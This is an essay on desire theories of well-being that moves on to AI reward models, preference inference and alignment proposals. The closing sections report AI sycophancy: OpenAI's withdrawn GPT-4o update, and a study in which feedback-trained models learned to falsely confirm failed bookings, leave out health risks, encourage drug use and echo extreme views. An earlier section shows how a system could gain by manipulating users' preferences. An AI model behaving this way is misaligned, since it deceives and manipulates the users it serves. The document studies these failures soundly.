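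Most people might reject the view that the grass counter's life is meaningless and think that his delight gives it some meaning, though perhaps less than a life of useful work would have. Bronsteen and colleagues note earlier research showing that either positive feelings or good objective conditions can lead people to call a life meaningful. In that research, which included six experiments and 2,539 participants, people thought that feeling fulfilled made a life more meaningful even when the fulfilment came from something senseless, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. But they did not consider the lives of people engaged in morally bad activities meaningful, however fulfilled those people felt.

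### Happy people who are deceived

The woman whose friends deceive her was supposed to show an advantage of desire theories over hedonism. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, studied reactions to a similar case, in which a man feels cheerful and satisfied only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after they learned of the deception. Some rated whether he was happy, while others rated whether he was doing well, had a good life or had a high degree of well-being.

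On all these measures, the man's feelings mattered far more than the facts he didn't know. The deception had some effect, more on ratings of "doing well" and "good life" than on ratings of "happy". In two further experiments, Kneer and Haybron combined good and bad feelings with good and bad circumstances. Circumstances again made a considerable difference, but feelings made a much larger one.

A desire theorist can take some comfort from this, because people apparently think that unnoticed deception can make someone worse off. But many philosophers have treated such deception as a serious loss, and an earlier, informal survey by Haybron had a result closer to their view. According to a blog post, *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, the people he asked said that a man who was wrong about almost everything in his life was happy but did not have well-being. That man's life was going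 catastrophically badly, which may explain the difference. Few people use the word "well-being" in conversation, and their understanding of it may depend a good deal on the story they are given.

### Happy people who do wrong

In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017) investigated whether people would call a contented but immoral person happy. For their first study, they recruited 294 people online and 299 academics, some of them experts on happiness. In one story, Sarah, a nurse, feels good almost every day, rarely feels bad and is highly satisfied with her life. She feels this way in the good version because she gives sick children vitamins that help them, and in the bad version because she poisons the children with pesticides, which she likes to think about doing as she falls asleep. Other stories were about a school janitor and an uncle.

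Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character was happy. Those who read only one version gave the good characters 6.34 on average and the bad ones 5.44. The gap was about the same when people read both versions and could see that the characters differed only morally. Happiness researchers did not differ from anyone else.

Another of these studies includes a character very like Feldman's terrorist. Phillips and colleagues told each of 201 people about a contented person who either devoted his life to white supremacy and violent terrorism or lived a shallow life of lying and using other people. They rated the terrorist's happiness at 5.74 and the liar's at 5.23, so people do not simply rate someone as less happy the more wicked he is.

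To check whether readers doubt that someone who poisons children really feels good, Phillips and colleagues asked 203 people to rate either whether a character was happy or whether the character felt good. Immorality lowered the ratings for "happy" from 6.59 to 5.87 but barely changed those for "feels good" (6.60 and 6.57). The researchers concluded that morality is part of the ordinary concept of happiness.

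They found no such effect for misfortunes unrelated to morality. In a study of 400 people, some read about characters who were very poor, had terrible jobs or lived in desolate places. Once participants knew that these characters felt good, they rated them almost as happy as wealthy people with comfortable jobs (6.20 against 6.49). Participants rated immoral characters who felt good at 4.93 and moral ones at 6.29. If people think of a pointless hobby as they think of a bad job, they would presumably call the grass counter happy.

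Kneer and Haybron (2023) interpret the results differently in their draft paper *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*. In the first study, the immoral characters still scored about 5.5, so on average people did think they were happy, whereas Plato argued that the unjust cannot be happy. Kneer and Haybron also suspect that many people take extreme cruelty as a sign of hidden turmoil, and refuse to believe a story in which the cruel character has none.

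Phillips and colleagues found evidence that partly supports this suspicion. They asked participants who had read both versions to explain their ratings. About 48 per cent of the explanations cited differences in what the characters experienced, although the stories described their experiences identically. Only about 22 per cent treated morality as directly relevant. Yet the ratings for "feels good" suggest that people accepted the description, so neither interpretation fits all the evidence.

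All these participants were judging happiness, which may differ from welfare. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, also by Kneer and Haybron, compares the two more directly. To keep participants from suspecting that the wrongdoers were secretly distressed, Kneer and Haybron chose wrongs committed against outsiders, mostly with the approval of the wrongdoer's own society. In one story, Simon is a wealthy plantation owner in the American South in the early 1800s whose slaves live in harsh conditions and are often treated cruelly. He pays little attention to the slaves, enjoys his family and hobbies, and sleeps well. Participants compared him with Bernard, an equally contented doctor. Other participants read about a warrior, or a businessman whose work harmed people in a distant country.

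The 283 participants, recruited through a research website, rated whether each man was happy, was doing well and led a good life. Immorality lowered the average rating for "leads a good life" by about one standard deviation, a large effect, but lowered the rating for "doing well" by less than half as much. This smaller effect came from about a quarter of the participants, and most gave the moral and immoral men exactly the same score for doing well.

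This is the best survey evidence for Heathwood's claim that we confuse welfare with other values. When asked whether a cruel man has a good life, people may say no even if they think he is doing very well. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* makes a similar point against philosophers who argue that wickedness is bad for the wicked because a wicked person does not seem to lead a good life.

But Simon ignores his slaves' suffering, whereas Feldman's terrorist wants children to suffer. A critic who thinks only that satisfying cruel desires brings no benefit can agree that Simon benefits from his family, hobbies and leisure. Sarah the nurse would suit a test of that view, but participants rated her happiness, not her welfare. A better test would ask how well life is going for the man who watches real films of suffering children and for the man who watches staged ones. If people gave both men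 the same rating, they would be rejecting what the simple theory implies.

### How much ordinary opinion matters

Professional philosophers seem to hold different views from the people in these surveys. Bronsteen and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 53 per cent of philosophers accepted objective list theories, 19 per cent accepted desire theories and 13 per cent accepted hedonism. Philosophers may share the ordinary reactions and then reject them after thinking about the arguments. Some may have thought that accepting hedonism meant rejecting every other view. Philosophical training may also change people's reactions, or philosophy may attract people with unusual reactions.

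It is not obvious whose reactions we should trust. Philosophers have more practice separating welfare from morality and accepting a story's stipulations, but many of them first read about the grass counter alongside an explanation of what the case was supposed to show. Ordinary people have not learned the standard verdict, but they may read quickly and fill in details the story leaves out.

Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that ordinary opinion is particularly relevant for anyone who accepts resonance. This seems to confuse what people care about with what they believe about welfare. Resonance makes Henry's welfare depend on whether he cares about insects, not on how he or anyone else would answer a questionnaire about his welfare. A desire theorist can consistently believe that most people are wrong about what makes their lives go well, as long as they care about the things she thinks benefit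 them.

The surveys are more useful against claims about what everyone finds obvious. Most of the participants who judged Simon believed that a wicked man was doing well, which is a problem for any philosopher who rejects the desire theory on the ground that nobody could believe this. But *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* allows that ordinary people may be mistaken, and that the results may not apply beyond speakers of American English.

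### Patients with anorexia nervosa

People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat, sometimes until they are in danger of dying. Some refuse treatment even then, and so appear to want thinness more than survival. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, a survey of psychiatrists, cites earlier research suggesting that patients may find it hard to accept treatment because their values have shifted and the disorder has become part of their sense of who they are. They may also be fighting their doctors for control.

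*Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* reports interviews in which all the participants agreed that doctors should override a refusal of treatment when necessary to save the patient's life. Most thought this self-evident, because nobody should be allowed to die of anorexia. Many had resisted or disagreed with their own compulsory treatment but were grateful for it in hindsight. One participant, however, approved of refeeding someone whose life was in danger until she was medically stable, but thought that nobody could be put into treatment unwillingly after that.

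A desire theorist can explain why treatment was good for these patients while still counting their desire to refuse it. Suppose a patient's desire not to be fed has an intensity of 9 in each of three months of forced treatment, which lowers her welfare by 27. She then lives for another five years, in which her satisfied desires exceed her frustrated ones by 2 each month. Those years add 120, so she is 93 better off than if she had died when the treatment began. Even on a theory that counts only desires, her strongest desire during treatment was a very poor guide to her welfare.

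Gratitude in hindsight is useful but inconclusive evidence. Someone who took the billionaire's drug and came to love her new life would be grateful too, and we might not accept her gratitude as proof that the drug benefited her. Researchers also cannot interview patients who died, and patients who still resent their treatment may be less willing to talk about it. The patients' gratitude would be more convincing if part of them had wanted help all along.

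*Problems of Control*, an article about mental capacity law, reports that participants in studies of anorexia by Jacinta Tan and colleagues had significant difficulty eating and accepting treatment even if they wanted to. It also discusses English court cases in which judges relied on a patient's lack of control. One judge referred to an obsessive fear of gaining weight that "overpowers all other thoughts", and another case concerned a woman who could not break out of a routine of punishing herself.

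These patients are very different from Rawls's grass counter, who enjoys counting and does not struggle against it. They are more like Quinn's man with the radios, at least when they are disposed to refuse food but find nothing attractive in refusing it. The woman who kept punishing herself resembles Kraut's guilty man, except that he chose his punishment and she apparently could not stop. Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to do something and being attracted to it therefore applies to real people, but it does not cover every patient, because some may be strongly attracted to thinness.

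Some clinicians would say that such a patient has "pathological values". *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* sets out this view and an objection to it. Standard tests may show that a patient understands her condition perfectly well without detecting the high value she places on thinness and avoiding food. Patients may also make decisions that conflict with their own stated goals. But critics object that some assessments are circular, because assessors take a patient's anorexia as grounds to presume that she cannot decide for herself, and then disregard her reasons.

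Philosophers who call a desire defective argue in a circle if their only evidence is what the desire is for. When a patient desires thinness, the conflict with her other goals, her distress and her later gratitude provide independent evidence that the desire is defective. A desire theorist can use this evidence because it concerns what the patient wants or will want. None of it is available for a grass counter who has no conflicting goals, is delighted with his life and never changes his mind.

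### Wanting to lose a healthy limb

A few people want surgeons to remove a healthy arm or leg, and some others want paralysis instead. Doctors call the condition body integrity dysphoria, formerly body integrity identity disorder. *Body Integrity Identity Disorder* (Blom, Hennekam and Denys, 2012), which draws on questionnaires from 54 people with the condition, describes it as rare and highly secretive.

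*Limb Amputations in Fixed Dystonia* summarises two earlier series of telephone interviews, with 52 and 20 people recruited over the internet. These people felt that their bodies were incomplete because they had a limb, most often a leg, that did not match their inner image of themselves. The feeling usually began in childhood and worsened with age, and in most cases it caused overwhelming anxiety and suffering. Many got some temporary relief from pretending to be an amputee, for example by binding up a leg or using crutches. Over time, most sought an amputation, injured themselves or tried to cut off the limb.

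People who want a healthy limb removed do not seem to want this out of ignorance of the facts. Kasten (2023) explains in *The Girl Who Wants to Get Rid of Her Left Leg* that they can feel, use and move the limb, but cannot accept it as part of their own body. Vividly imagining what a healthy leg is good for might not change what they want. An idealised desire theory might therefore have to count satisfying this desire as good for them, just as it might for the grass counter.

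It is less clear whether they want the amputation for its own sake. According to *ICD-11 Diagnosis of Body Integrity Dysphoria*, a 2025 case report, researchers first classed the condition as a sexual interest in amputation, but now think the desire comes from wanting to restore one's bodily identity. If the basic desire is to have a body that feels complete, the amputation may be only a means. A treatment that made the leg feel like part of the person would then satisfy the same desire without the disability. Someone who could have this treatment and still insisted on losing the leg would be a better example of a person with a basic desire for something harmful.

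The desire for amputation is also easier to understand than it first appears. Most people have never felt that one of their legs did not belong to them, but they can see why someone who felt this would want to be rid of it. On Bruckner's view, a person who can explain what attracts her to an amputation may benefit from one. Kasten (2025), in *Body Integrity Dysphoria (BID)*, surveyed 22 experts from 11 countries. On average, they did not classify people with this desire as mentally or psychiatrically ill, and they thought a neurological misconnection was the most likely cause. This is a small group, and their opinion does not show whether an amputation would be good for anyone.

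A desire theorist need not conclude that amputation would be good for the person who wants it. She has to weigh ending a severe and lasting frustration against everything he could no longer do without the limb, including things he has not yet thought of wanting to do. Hedonists would make a similar comparison with his distress. An objective list theorist who thinks that a healthy body is good for people whatever they want would count losing the limb as a further harm, though she could still recommend the operation if his suffering was bad enough.

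Another difference is that the people in these interviews suffer from not having what they want, while the grass counter has what he wants every day. This is partly because of how doctors define the condition. The diagnosis requires an intense and persistent desire for a disability, together with persistent discomfort or a strong feeling that one's present body is wrong, with harmful consequences. Someone who thought it might be pleasant to have one leg but was content with two would not meet this definition. Such people also have little reason to see a doctor, so clinical studies are a poor place to look for contented people with strange desires.

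## What choices and ratings can reveal about a person's good

Economists usually look at what people choose rather than what they say in surveys and interviews, and developers of AI systems now collect choices on a very large scale. To train a chatbot, they show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A developer who takes a high score to mean that an answer is good for the person who receives it is relying on something like a desire theory of well-being.

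### From choices to scores

Reward models usually assume that people tend to choose what they value more, but sometimes slip, and slip less often when the difference is large. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the general formula for this assumption. When there are only two options, A and B, it comes to:

*probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

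If A and B have equal scores, the probability of choosing A over B is one half. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability is about 73 per cent, and if A scores 3 points more, it is about 95 per cent. A's score minus B's is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

To fit the model, a developer adjusts the scores until the choices people made are as probable as possible. Suppose the grass counter chooses counting over a walk nine times in ten. If the two activities had equal scores, the probability of his exact sequence of choices would be about 0.001. With a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, the probability reaches its maximum of about 0.039, so the model scores counting about 2.2 points above the walk.

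One man delights in counting, another is compelled to count, like Quinn's man with the radios, and a third counts only as an excuse to avoid company. If each chooses counting nine times in ten, each gets a gap of 2.2, but on Heathwood's theory counting is good in itself only for the first man.

The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how much someone wants a thing. A man who finds counting only slightly more appealing than walking, but always notices the difference, will choose counting ten times out of ten, and a larger gap will always fit his choices better than a smaller one. Another man might love counting far more but choose it less consistently because he is absent-minded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' formula includes a number for how reliably a person chooses what he values more, but we cannot work out that number from his choices between these two activities. If we double it, the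 same choices give a gap of 1.1 instead of 2.2.

The gap also doesn't show whether either option is good for him. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* notes that someone may prefer not having a headache to having one, yet be neutral about not having one. If every satisfied preference were a benefit, she could improve her life by acquiring many preferences against headaches she was never going to have. The paper also describes a woman with two possible lives. If she led the first, she would feel neutral about it (0) and dislike the alternative (−2). If she led the second, she would like it (6) but like the alternative even more (8). She would choose the first life whichever she was leading, but the second is the only one she would like while living it. The paper concludes that a person's preferences between two lives do not determine which is better for her. A desire theorist can agree by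 judging each life by the desires she would have in it, which means comparing 0 with 6.

### Separating values from mistakes

We could learn more about the three counters by offering them other choices. The man who is avoiding company would probably prefer an empty beach to a crowded lawn. The compelled man might accept a treatment that removed his compulsion. An observer might naturally hope to work out what anyone values from enough choices of this kind.

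Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this hope is mistaken. They suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. To explain this behaviour, the observer needs an account of what the person values and an account of how he gets from his values to his actions, including all his biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part a "planner". They show that any values whatever will fit the behaviour if we combine them with a suitable planner. The grass counter's behaviour, for instance, fits each of these explanations:

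- He values nothing, and simply does what he does.
- At every moment he values doing exactly what he does, and he is perfectly rational.
- At every moment he values not doing what he does, and he is perfectly irrational.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Any program that explains the man's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. The three strange explanations need little else, so they are among the simplest. A sensible explanation, in which he loves counting, dislikes crowds and sometimes misjudges the weather, also has to specify how much he loves counting and how bad his judgment is.

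Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose counting has a value of +1 for the man, walking has a value of −1, and he picks whatever has the highest value. If we reverse both parts, counting has a value of −1, walking has a value of +1, and he picks whatever has the lowest value. He loves counting in the first explanation, whereas in the second he hates it and always ends up doing it by mistake. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, and the second takes only a couple of extra minus signs to write down.

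For their formal results, Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, because the length of a program depends on the language. They have not proved that sensible explanations are more complex than the strange ones, but they support this claim with evidence that people's judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and even with the order in which researchers ask questions. But the point about reversing the signs does not depend on that claim.

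Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading if the subject is welfare, because for a desire theorist, what the man wants is an ordinary fact about his mind. But his behaviour also depends on other facts about his mind, and an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot separate his desires from the rest.

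One of their examples shows how facts about someone's mind might help. Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she decides to match his bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think from his manner that his hand is even better. These opposite aims lead to the same action. We could tell which she had if we could look at her reasoning and see whether she was estimating probabilities from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, and we can't learn that from her behaviour alone either.

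### Assumptions that help

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which values are likely. A few of them have been useful in practice.

Researchers who build reward models usually assume that people choose better options more often, which rules out the man who always does what he hates. This assumption works well if people's mistakes are random, but many are not. If a woman takes the same wrong turning on her way home every evening, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that she likes the longer route. Some researchers have therefore built particular biases into their models, such as a preference for immediate rewards. This helps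 only with the biases they have thought of. Others have tried to learn people's biases and preferences together, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, they still have to restrict what the biases could be.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, an approach known as resource rationality. The woman may then take the wrong turning because she is tired and following a habit saves her the effort of planning. An observer who assumes this will give more weight to choices people make after long thought, which seems right for someone who orders a haircutting device at two in the morning. The assumption also supports the grass counter's claim to love counting, since he is intelligent and has had years to think about it. But it does not rule out compulsion, because a compelled man may think for years and still be unable to stop.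 Armstrong and Mindermann also doubted that anyone could explain most human biases this way in practice.

In ordinary life we would tell the three counters apart by looking at their faces and talking to them. A man who smiles as he counts and is disappointed when it rains probably enjoys counting. Almost everyone would accept this inference, but it assumes that smiles usually go with enjoyment. It also requires seeing how he reacts, which a record of his choices doesn't show.

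### The Tuesday bookings

The man with Future-Tuesday Indifference is harder to interpret because his choices conflict. Suppose he chooses the Tuesday operation over the milder Wednesday one nine times in ten on other days, but only one time in ten on Tuesdays, when he is in agony and begs to swap. A reward model trained on his choices would then rank the two operations differently depending on whether he chose on Tuesdays or on other days.

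| When he answers | How often he chooses the Tuesday operation | Gap in favour of Tuesday |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monday only | 90% | 2.2 |
| Tuesday only | 10% | −2.2 |
| Monday and Tuesday equally often | 50% | 0 |
| Every day of the week equally often | 79% | 1.3 |

If the developer collects the same number of answers on Monday and Tuesday, the model scores the operations equally, which does not match his attitude on either day. If the developer collects answers throughout the week, the model scores the agonising operation higher, because he prefers it on the six days that are not Tuesday. Collecting more answers would make this result more precise, but it would not make the result any better for him.

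An observer who saw only the bookings made by Parfit's man could not tell him from Indy, Street's character who does not mind pain on Tuesdays. The assumption that people make sensible use of what they know would even suggest that he was Indy, because the bookings are reasonable for someone who does not mind the pain. His pleas on Tuesday show that he does mind it, provided the observer takes pleas as a sign of suffering.

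Once the observer has understood the man correctly, she still has to decide what is good for him. Concurrence would favour the Wednesday operation, but it is part of a theory of welfare, and she cannot infer it from his choices.

### Pooling many people's choices

The models so far have each used one person's choices, but developers nearly always combine the choices of many people. Suppose 100 people choose between counting grass and going for a walk, and 99 choose the walk. The model scores the walk higher by ln 99, or about 4.6. Unless it has information about who is asking, it will apply this score to the grass counter too, and a chatbot trained to maximise the score would recommend the walk to him. That recommendation gives him no reason to think counting is bad for him, and it would be the same even if every philosopher accepted Heathwood's arguments.

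If the 99 people were saying what they would enjoy, their answers are evidence about themselves, not about the counter. If they were saying what would be better for him, their answers are at least relevant, but may reflect the same intuition that Heathwood thinks confuses welfare with excellence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against mixing up these kinds of answers. In one of their examples, most people say they would enjoy a chatbot that could write out copyrighted stories. This is evidence about what would please them, but not about whether such a chatbot would be good once we consider the law and the interests of writers.

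Pooling also loses information about how strongly people want things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual method is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many alternatives each voter places below them. With two options, this is a majority vote. Suppose 99 people want a city to pave a lawn, each with an intensity of 0.1, and the grass counter wants it left alone with an intensity of 20. Paving would satisfy desires with a total intensity of 9.9 and frustrate one with an intensity of 20. A desire theorist who wanted to maximise total welfare would leave the lawn alone, but the pooled model would favour paving it.

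Some of this is easy to fix. A developer can give the model information about the user, so that the counter's own choices determine what it recommends to him. Where one decision affects everyone, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people it affects most. This would help the counter keep his lawn. It would also help protect people from cruel desires, because the people a cruel man wants to hurt have more at stake than he does.

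### Harsanyi's exclusion

In 1955, Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports a well-known argument for adding up everyone's preferences with their strengths included. Suppose the members of a group and a planner all have preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the planner prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does. Then the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi also argued that the weights should be equal, because that is what someone would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone in the group.

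But such a sum includes cruel preferences. If a child's suffering frustrates desires with a total intensity of 1,000, and 10,001 people each want to watch it with an intensity of 0.1, the sum is higher if they watch. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the sum. He argued that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person never obliges us to help him hurt another out of malice.

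This is a plausible view about what we owe to cruel people, but it doesn't settle the question about their welfare. Harsanyi could exclude the terrorist's desire to see children suffer and still agree with Heathwood that satisfying it benefits him. The exclusion also doesn't apply to the grass counter, who bears nobody ill will. A critic who thinks neither man benefits from getting what he wants needs a different argument.

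The exclusion is also hard to apply to a record of choices. Suppose two men vote to close a neighbour's bar. One cannot sleep because of the noise, and the other resents the neighbour's success. Harsanyi would count the first man's preference and exclude the second's, but their votes are the same. To tell the two preferences apart, someone would have to find out why each man wants the bar to close.

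### What a system could aim at

An AI system that helps people needs a way to handle these problems, and the main proposals resemble philosophers' replies to the imagined cases.

The simplest approach is to take a user's preferences as they are, much as an actualist desire theory does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is reasonable for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to weigh quality against cost. A program that finds the grass counter a large lawn does not have to decide whether counting is good for him. But a program that looks only at a user's latest request will give a thirsty man directions to a polluted river, which harms him even according to the desire theory.

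Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something closer to an idealised theory. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggested that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together, acting where people's improved wishes agree. This would deal with the polluted river. But besides the familiar doubts about whether anyone could be fully informed, even one person's improved wishes may conflict. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she stays single. Telling her this may help if she wants to marry only on condition that she will still want to be married, but not if she has a religious ideal of marriage that does not depend on how she will feel. Her wishes may differ between the two lives however much she knows.

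Extrapolation can also lead to paternalism. If the grass counter asks for a lawn and the system predicts that a better-informed version of him would want piano lessons, he cannot check the prediction. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that this approach treats people as "black boxes", whose behaviour the system observes to simulate what they might want. The danger is smaller if the system tells the user what it knows and lets him decide. For example, it can tell the thirsty man that the river is polluted instead of acting on a prediction of what he would want.

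Klingefjord and colleagues would rather ask people for their reasons. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she values. This distinction resembles the one between basic desires and desires for means, and asking people to describe what they see in a thing resembles Bruckner's condition.

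Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and politics. Each participant considered one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot interviewed participants about what was important to consider in answering, and 97 per cent ended up with a description of at least one value. Participants then read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether those people had become wiser. The researchers used these judgments to build a network that ranked the values for each kind of situation. About 89 per cent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

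The network may also represent minorities better than a vote. A value common among women who had considered having an abortion rose in the network's ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted votes for each value instead. This is only one value in one situation, but it suggests that people can recognise the wisdom of someone with more experience.

The grass counter might still do badly. If he "just likes" counting, he may have nothing for the interviewer to record. If he can say that he loves noticing how the blades differ, the interviewer can record this. But if most people read a story in which a man like him takes up botany, and judge that the man has become wiser, the network will rank botany above counting, and the majority will have overruled him after all. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that an AI model wrote the stories and could have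 swayed the participants. Participants also said how a chatbot should advise people, so their approval of the process is not evidence that following the advice would make anyone better off.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving up preferences as the target. They think that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms. They argue that developers already do roughly this. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether they are helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves.

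For a general assistant, the norms would come from an ideal of good assistance. A good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants. It also accepts that some choices have no best answer, such as whether to stay poor in a democracy or move to a richer country without political freedom. If someone chose each option half the time, a reward model would score the two options equally, as if she were indifferent between them. A good assistant would help her understand the choice and let her make it. It would also refuse to help one person harm another.

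This proposal fits well with Heathwood's separation of welfare from other values. An assistant can refuse to help the terrorist without denying that he would benefit, and can help the grass counter without settling whether he benefits. The proposal is less helpful when a user asks which of two lives would be better for him, because the assistant then needs some view about welfare or has to admit that it has none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that an assistant might dissuade an angry user from acting against his "better nature", but someone has to decide which of his desires belong to that nature.

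Norms can be paternalistic too, if the people who agree on them think that counting grass is a waste of time. One version of the proposal offers some protection, because it requires norms that nobody could reasonably reject. The grass counter could surely reject a norm requiring assistants to keep him away from lawns. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), supporters of the reason-based and norm-based proposals together apply "thick models of value" to institutions as well as AI systems. Thick concepts, such as beauty and health, both describe and evaluate a thing. They could record that counting is soothing or absorbing, whereas a bare preference records only that the man chose it. But we could know that counting is soothing and still not know how much good it does him.

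### Preferences the system has changed

All these proposals are harder to carry out if the system affects what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences by interacting with AI systems, rather than only revealing preferences they already had. If a system aims only to satisfy the preferences people express, its success doesn't show whether it respected their wishes or shaped them. A system that gives the grass counter more lawns may get the same score as one that persuades him to want whatever is easiest to supply.

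Armstrong and Mindermann show how a system could have an incentive to manipulate a man into having new preferences even if it assigned a low probability to those being his real ones. Suppose leaving him alone would give him a life worth 50 by his present preferences, while manipulating him would give him a life worth 49 by those preferences and 100 by the new ones. If the system assigns a 5 per cent probability to the new preferences being his real ones, the expected value of manipulating him is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 49 = 51.55. This is more than the 50 from leaving him alone, so the system would manipulate him.

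They add that if a person is not fully rational, a system could often serve his existing preferences better by taking control away from him. They would like to call this "overriding" his preferences, which they define as putting him in a situation where his actions serve his own values poorly. But as they recognise, this definition also covers a system that leaves an irrational person alone when it could have made him rational, so it doesn't distinguish manipulating someone from not interfering with him.

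A desire theorist can object to manipulation in the way that Yu objects to the pilot's pill. If the counter wants, with an intensity of 10, not to have his psychology changed artificially, manipulating him frustrates a desire that the sum above left out. As with the pill, though, a theory with concurrence counts this frustration only if he still has the desire after the change.

It would also be a mistake to forbid every change to a person's preferences. Yu describes a man who badly wants to be taller. He can never satisfy this desire, and he would be much better off content with his height. Yu also describes someone who prefers Japanese food to Burmese food only because she has never tried Burmese food, and who would love it if she did. A friend who took her to a Burmese restaurant would change her preferences and do her a favour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some changes are legitimate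 and others are not, and that it is hard to say which.

One difference is that the friend can tell her he hopes to give her a taste for Burmese food. She can then decide whether to go, and she can stop eating if she doesn't like it. A system could likewise tell the grass counter that it was trying to interest him in botany, and he could refuse. His consent would not prove that botany was better for him. People can be wrong about how much they will like something they agree to try, and a persuasive system could shape his decision to agree as easily as it shaped his tastes.

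## Experiments with systems trained on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, that early users seemed to like. The company withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI 2025) describes what went wrong. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

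OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6.

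Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went by the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add such tests, and to block future releases over a model's behaviour even when the results from users look good.

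The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement about the update, in which the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A desire theorist could accept this explanation. A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer just after reading it, not what she will want once she has acted on the advice, much as the Tuesday man's booking records what he wants on Monday. But this is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, and OpenAI did not measure whether anyone was worse off.

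### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect of ratings in isolation. They repeatedly trained a small language model to produce more of the answers that got a thumbs-up and fewer of those that got a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The trained model behaved almost entirely acceptably at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Three of the four situations they simulated involve different problems with desires:

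- A user asks for help booking a flight, and the booking fails without her seeing it. The model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. The user's approval is ill-informed.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it. Here the system arouses the desire.
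- A user feels tempted by something like drugs and gives high ratings to encouragement. The model learned to encourage him. If he also wants to stay off drugs, his desire conflicts with his other aims.

In the fourth situation, the model learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

On most desire theories, the false booking is clearly bad for the woman. If she wants to be in New York on Friday with an intensity of 9, a false confirmation leaves that desire frustrated, however pleased she is with it. On the theory Heathwood preferred in his dissertation, only perceived satisfaction counts, so the false booking would not count as bad for her until she discovered the problem at the airport.

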